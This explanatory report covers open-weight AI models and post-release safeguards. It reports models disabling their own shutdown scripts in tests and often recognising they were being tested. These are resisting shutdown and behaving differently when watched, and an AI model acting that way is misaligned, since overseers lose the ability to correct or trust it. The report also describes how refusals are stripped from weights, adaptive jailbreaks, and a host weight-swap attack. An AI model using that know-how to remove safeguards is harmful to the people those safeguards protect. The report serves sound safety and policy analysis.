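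David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar claim about Kimi K3, writing on social media that it had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His post is weak evidence, and he wrote it while arguing against restrictions on American models.

Closed models can meet some of this demand. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialised security model more permissive in June. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Such arrangements help defenders without giving everyone the same abilities. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access, while anyone can prepare an open-weight model in advance.

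Experts disagree about whether the benefits justify publishing altered models for anyone to download. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that the models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but thinks distributing them freely creates obvious risks. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts the benefits outweigh the risks (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, wants to find ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

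Woodward also points out that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, so ready-made copies mainly help people with less skill or patience. The same is true of legitimate users, since a security researcher can usually make a private altered copy. As safeguards become easier to remove, public copies matter less to both criminals and legitimate users.

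## Who can add or restore safeguards after the weights are released?

Several groups can add safeguards to an open-weight model after its release, but each reaches only some copies. A company that adapts or runs a model can restore its refusals. Hosts can filter what their customers do with the largest models, which few people can run themselves. Sites like Hugging Face can take files down, and governments can regulate companies in their jurisdiction. None of them can fix a copy on a private machine if the owner wants it to stay unsafe.

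### One repair for many derivatives

The maker of a derivative has the best chance to prevent safety drift because they control the fine-tuning. A simple precaution is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) found that a few hundred such examples made fine-tuned models much safer, although too many made them refuse harmless requests.

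A company that downloads somebody else's derivative usually doesn't have the training data and may not be able to afford more training. Han and Takahashi, who audited public derivatives for Japan's NICT, designed a safety repair for such companies. They compute it once from the official instruct version of a base model, and an operator can then add it to any derivative of the same base without further training.

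As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers gave the instruct version many harmful and harmless requests and recorded these lists just before the model answered. For each layer, they averaged the lists for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction v that roughly separates requests the model ought to refuse from those it ought to answer.

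The repair strengthens whatever the layer writes in that direction. If W is one of the layer's tables of weights, the repaired version is

W + λv(vᵀW),

where λ sets the strength. The expression vᵀW picks out the part of the output that lies along v, so the repair multiplies that part by 1 + λ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. With λ at 0.2, the value used for the smallest models, an output of 5 along v becomes 6. Finding the directions for a small model took a minute or two on one graphics card. The repair is a small separate file, so an operator can remove it if it causes trouble.

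Han and Takahashi compared six versions of the repair on small models and also tried one of them on larger models. The table shows that version's average effect in points, and positive numbers are improvements. The overall figure is the average of the four scores.

| Derivatives tested | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Overall | Share of overall loss recovered |
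|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 | None |

The 55% for the small Llama models is an average of very different results. These derivatives had lost 4.9 points on harmful requests, and the repair added 8.5, putting them above the instruct version. They had also lost 9.5 points of general ability, and the repair restored none of it. There is no reason to expect that making a model more likely to refuse would restore lost knowledge, so the overall figure understates how well the repair did its main job.

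The small Qwen derivatives mostly had a different problem, which was refusing harmless requests. On average they refused far more of these than the instruct version did, though they handled harmful requests just as well. The repair pushes a model towards refusing, so it made the problem slightly worse. An operator who tested one of these models first might reasonably decide not to use the repair.

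The repair worked less well on larger models. It recovered a tenth of the overall loss for Llama-3.1-8B, and for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models the extra refusals and lost ability slightly outweighed the gains in safety. The researchers tested only four derivatives of each. They also tried only one version of the repair on them, so a better one may exist.

Three of the eight small Llama derivatives lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points overall, even though the group's average improved. When the researchers recalculated the directions for one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, using everyday requests from Alpaca as the harmless examples, its loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5. The same change helped a Qwen derivative overall, although it reduced the gain on harmful requests from 4.6 points to 1.6. Some of the side effects therefore seem to come from the choice of examples and may be avoidable.

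Small gains in this study are hard to trust. All three AI judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, and relying on a single judge could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. In one case the judges changed their verdict from compliance to refusal, although the answers before and after the repair opened with the same words about what malware authors could do. The test prompts were also fixed, so the results don't show how a repaired model would respond to someone who kept adjusting prompts until one worked.

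Two older methods, RESTA and SafetyLock, also apply one repair to many derivatives. On the small Llama models, RESTA matched the new method's overall gain and made the models accept slightly more harmless requests, though it did less to make them refuse harmful ones. SafetyLock made the models refuse so many harmless requests that their overall score fell.

All of these tests reused a repair only among models with the same base. The direction v is a list of numbers in the internal coordinates of one base model and would be meaningless in a model from another family. Han and Takahashi therefore imagine a library with one repair for each family. A single repair can serve more derivatives when more of them share a base, which is one way a dominant model could help safety after its release.

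The repair also works only if whoever runs the model is willing to apply it. Setting λ to −1 in the same formula removes everything a layer writes along v, which is essentially how many people deliberately strip refusals from models. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the repair files as potentially dangerous and favour releasing them in stages. Withholding the files would probably not hinder attackers much, since they can compute the directions themselves from the public weights.

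Repackagers could build a repair into the compressed copies they publish, so that it reaches people who would never look for one. But they would have to be confident that it didn't damage the models, because users who got too many refusals could download a copy without the repair.

### Why the largest models give hosts more power

A model's size largely determines whether people run it themselves or use it through a host. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. At the same compression, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1,400 gigabytes. Just storing the weights would take 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, so nearly everyone who uses Kimi K3 does so through a host.

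A host can filter requests, close accounts and set terms that the developer didn't. NVIDIA offers a DeepSeek model under its own service terms and model agreement, and its listing, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, mentions the MIT licence only as additional information. NVIDIA's terms bind people who use its service, but someone who gets the weights directly from DeepSeek needs to follow only the MIT licence.

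The best recent evidence of what a host's filters can achieve comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two organizations agreed on the payment in advance, and DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of what the model could do, 13 of how it tended to behave, and seven of how well it resisted attacks. Concordia AI also compared the model with DeepSeek's April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

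Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails, which ChinaTechNews calls "provider-side" filters. The guardrails reduced tampering with shutdown scripts from 40% of relevant cases to 12%.

Concordia AI also tried to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, and adapted them as it went. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, again depending on the type of risk, with the largest improvement for biological risks.

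The exact shutdown figures may not reflect ordinary use, because the model often seemed to realise it was being tested, including in the shutdown tests. The difference between 40% and 12% is better evidence than either number alone, as long as the model was about equally suspicious in both conditions.

Like DeepSeek's own tests without filters, Concordia AI's unguarded tests did not cover a model with its refusal training removed. Concordia AI sent all its requests through an API, the interface that lets one program use another, which left that training intact. Even that training may not be very strong. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

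A second evaluation suggests that an explicit instruction can act as a safeguard without a host. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a newer and smaller DeepSeek model in October. It found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when it was only warned that it would be stopped, and in between 2% and 2.6% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

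Anyone who runs the model can add a sentence like that, even on a laptop. If the test is a fair guide, the sentence protects an operator from a model that misbehaves. It doesn't stop an operator who wants to use the model to cause harm, because the operator writes the instructions.

### How hosts can fail, and how they compare with PC makers

A host can also lose a model's safeguards without noticing. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an attack on Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models. On 8 November, an intruder replaced the weights of a DeepSeek model on the company's service with a publicly available copy that someone had altered to remove refusals. Customers used the altered copy for more than two days. Prime Intellect later tested the copy and found that it refused almost nothing, but its scores on two tests of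 ability were unchanged.

Moonshot's published comparisons of hosts could easily miss a swap like this, because they measure accuracy. A host could catch it by sending its own service a few dozen harmful requests every hour, or by regularly checking that the weights on its servers match the original file. Hosts also have reason to run a separate filter, which might have kept working after the intruder replaced the model.

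Like PC makers, hosts decide what is switched on when a customer starts using the product. But a PC maker in the MS-DOS years lost contact with a machine after selling it, while a host can change its filter for every customer overnight. Hosts therefore have something like the update channel that Microsoft later had with Windows. The model's developer doesn't have this channel unless it is also the host.

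Customers can avoid a host's restrictions more easily than PC buyers could avoid MS-DOS, though. A buyer who disliked the software on one clone would find much the same MS-DOS on the next, whereas a strict host's customers can often find the same model elsewhere with fewer restrictions. Some would have good reasons to move, as Hugging Face did in July when commercial providers blocked its investigation of a break-in. A blocked criminal can move just as easily, so one host's filter mainly stops people who don't try very hard.

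If every major host filtered the same dangerous requests, users would find it harder to avoid the filters by switching hosts. Their remaining option would be to rent servers and load the weights themselves. The cloud company may have rules against crime, but it doesn't normally read what its customers type into their own software. Renting enough servers for Kimi K3 costs much more than opening an account with a host, so shared filtering would deter casual misuse more than it would deter a well-funded group.

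### What Hugging Face can take down

Hugging Face's content policy is aimed mainly at illegal or abusive material, such as malware and nonconsensual sexual images. The site evidently doesn't take down models just because their refusals have been removed, since it hosts thousands labelled as altered this way. It also lets publishers restrict access to their models, for instance by requiring users to log in and accept conditions before downloading the files.

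Hugging Face has limited access to individual models after their release. In 2022 a YouTuber published GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Hugging Face first restricted the model and then disabled downloads, but people who already had the files could keep using and sharing them.

A broader ban would probably cut downloads sharply at first. A handful of accounts supply most of the downloads of altered text models, so Hugging Face could quickly remove most of the popular copies. But other accounts could upload them again under less obvious names, and other sites could host them. Anyone with a cheap laptop could also make new ones from the official small models, which would still be available.

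Hugging Face could do more about accidental drift, because people who don't want an unsafe model have no reason to avoid its help. Its pages already show which base model a derivative came from. If it ran a standard set of safety tests on popular derivatives and showed the results beside the base model's, a clinic or a retailer could see before using a model that it had lost half its refusals. Safety tests often give conflicting results, so the page would need several, including tests for excessive refusals. Hugging Face would also have to pay for the computing, although it could start with the small share of models that account for most downloads.

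### The EU's duties for developers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

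The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

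The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, this could end its use within hours. If it is an open-weight model, the developer could delete the official files and stop its own service, but it couldn't retrieve copies that others had already downloaded. The EU's power over open-weight models is therefore greatest before release, when the threat of a fine may persuade a developer to test more carefully.

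People who modify a model can become responsible under the Act too. According to guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an ordinary model, the modifier's documentation duties then cover only its changes.

Very few derivatives come near that threshold. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 100 examples of 200 tokens each takes about 10¹⁵ calculations, roughly one 250-millionth of the threshold. Even fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take only about 1/5,000 of the threshold.

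Training a model on a hundred examples can be enough to remove most of its refusals, so the amount of computing power used to modify a model is almost useless for judging whether the change made it less safe. Computing power is still a sensible way to identify companies that have practically built a new model, and using it spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork.

The Act regulates some uses separately. A company that puts an adapted model into a system for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, has duties however little the model was fine-tuned. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules. They wouldn't cover most general chatbots, or people who use a private copy to commit crimes.

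### American and Chinese measures

The United States could require hosts to filter certain requests or forbid them to offer a particular model, because its law applies to Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies. Either rule would affect a great many people who use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but not those who use a Chinese host or run a copy that was already downloaded. Banning a model would also take it away from defenders who rely on it.

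American authorities have used their power as customers more readily. In 2025, several states and federal agencies barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. These bans protect government data but have little effect on what anyone else does with the weights.

The government also tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. Such a test gives an idea of how long defenders have to prepare, though it adds no safeguard to the model. An ability that appears in a closed American model may be available in open weights less than a year later. In that time, the closed model's developer could help software companies find and fix weaknesses that an open model would later make easier to exploit.

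China has more direct power over the companies that publish the most capable open weights. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have made companies that offer such services to the Chinese public responsible for what the services produce, even when they build on another developer's open model. The rules thus put much of the burden on hosts, but they do not cover people abroad who download the weights.

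On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls that would reach further. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and not directed at any country.

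According to AsiaOne, the draft doesn't cover foreign customers who use a model through a website, app or API, or technology that is already public through an open-source release. It would also simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The published weights of GLM-5.3 would therefore seem to be exempt, and the government's main opportunity to act would come before a developer publishes a model's weights.

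The ban's scope would depend largely on how officials interpreted the categories. A program designed only to write malware would clearly fall under it. A general coding model can also write malware if someone removes its refusals, but a ban on exporting every such model would end China's open releases of advanced models. The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, so it presumably intends a narrower ban.

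Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Companies had to begin registering certain transfers the day the government published the draft, before the rules were final. Reuters had reported in July that officials were also talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Strict limits could slow the spread of dangerous abilities more than any filter added later, although China might adopt them mainly to keep an advantage over other countries.

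Chinese developers have also started to bring in outside testers voluntarily. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release in November. At that stage, a developer can still use the results to change the weights that everyone will download.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

All these efforts would be easier if a model's safeguards stayed in place when people altered it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, identify 16 unsolved problems. They don't expect anyone to make a model that can't be altered. Enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this too expensive or difficult for most people.

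A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it, instead of relying on refusal training, which leaves that knowledge in the model. Anyone who wanted to add the knowledge later would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and computing power than removing refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters that were trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the request, for instance through a search tool.

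Filtering doesn't always work well. Casper and colleagues cite research that found one form of it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering seems to create lasting safeguards when it removes most of a scientific field, but not when it targets a very narrow topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. A model can probably infer a narrow missing topic from related material, and an attacker can teach it a tendency with few examples.

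Cyberattacks may be the hardest case because a model learns to find weaknesses in software from much the same material whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. If a developer removed that material, the model would be worse at writing secure code, one of the main things customers want from it.

Filtering also has practical drawbacks. The method used by O'Brien and colleagues added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. A developer has to catch dangerous material in many languages, and may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run. Casper and colleagues add that larger models might need stricter filtering, since they may learn more from the few dangerous documents that remain.

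The other approach is to train a finished model so that its safeguards resist later fine-tuning. The hardened versions of Llama 3 in TamperBench still fall well short of this goal. Such training could still reduce the accidental weakening of safeguards during fine-tuning, which is easier than stopping an attacker.

Both approaches depend on the original developer, who has to use them before release. A derivative maker can't filter data that the base model was already trained on, and a host can't remove knowledge from copies it doesn't run.
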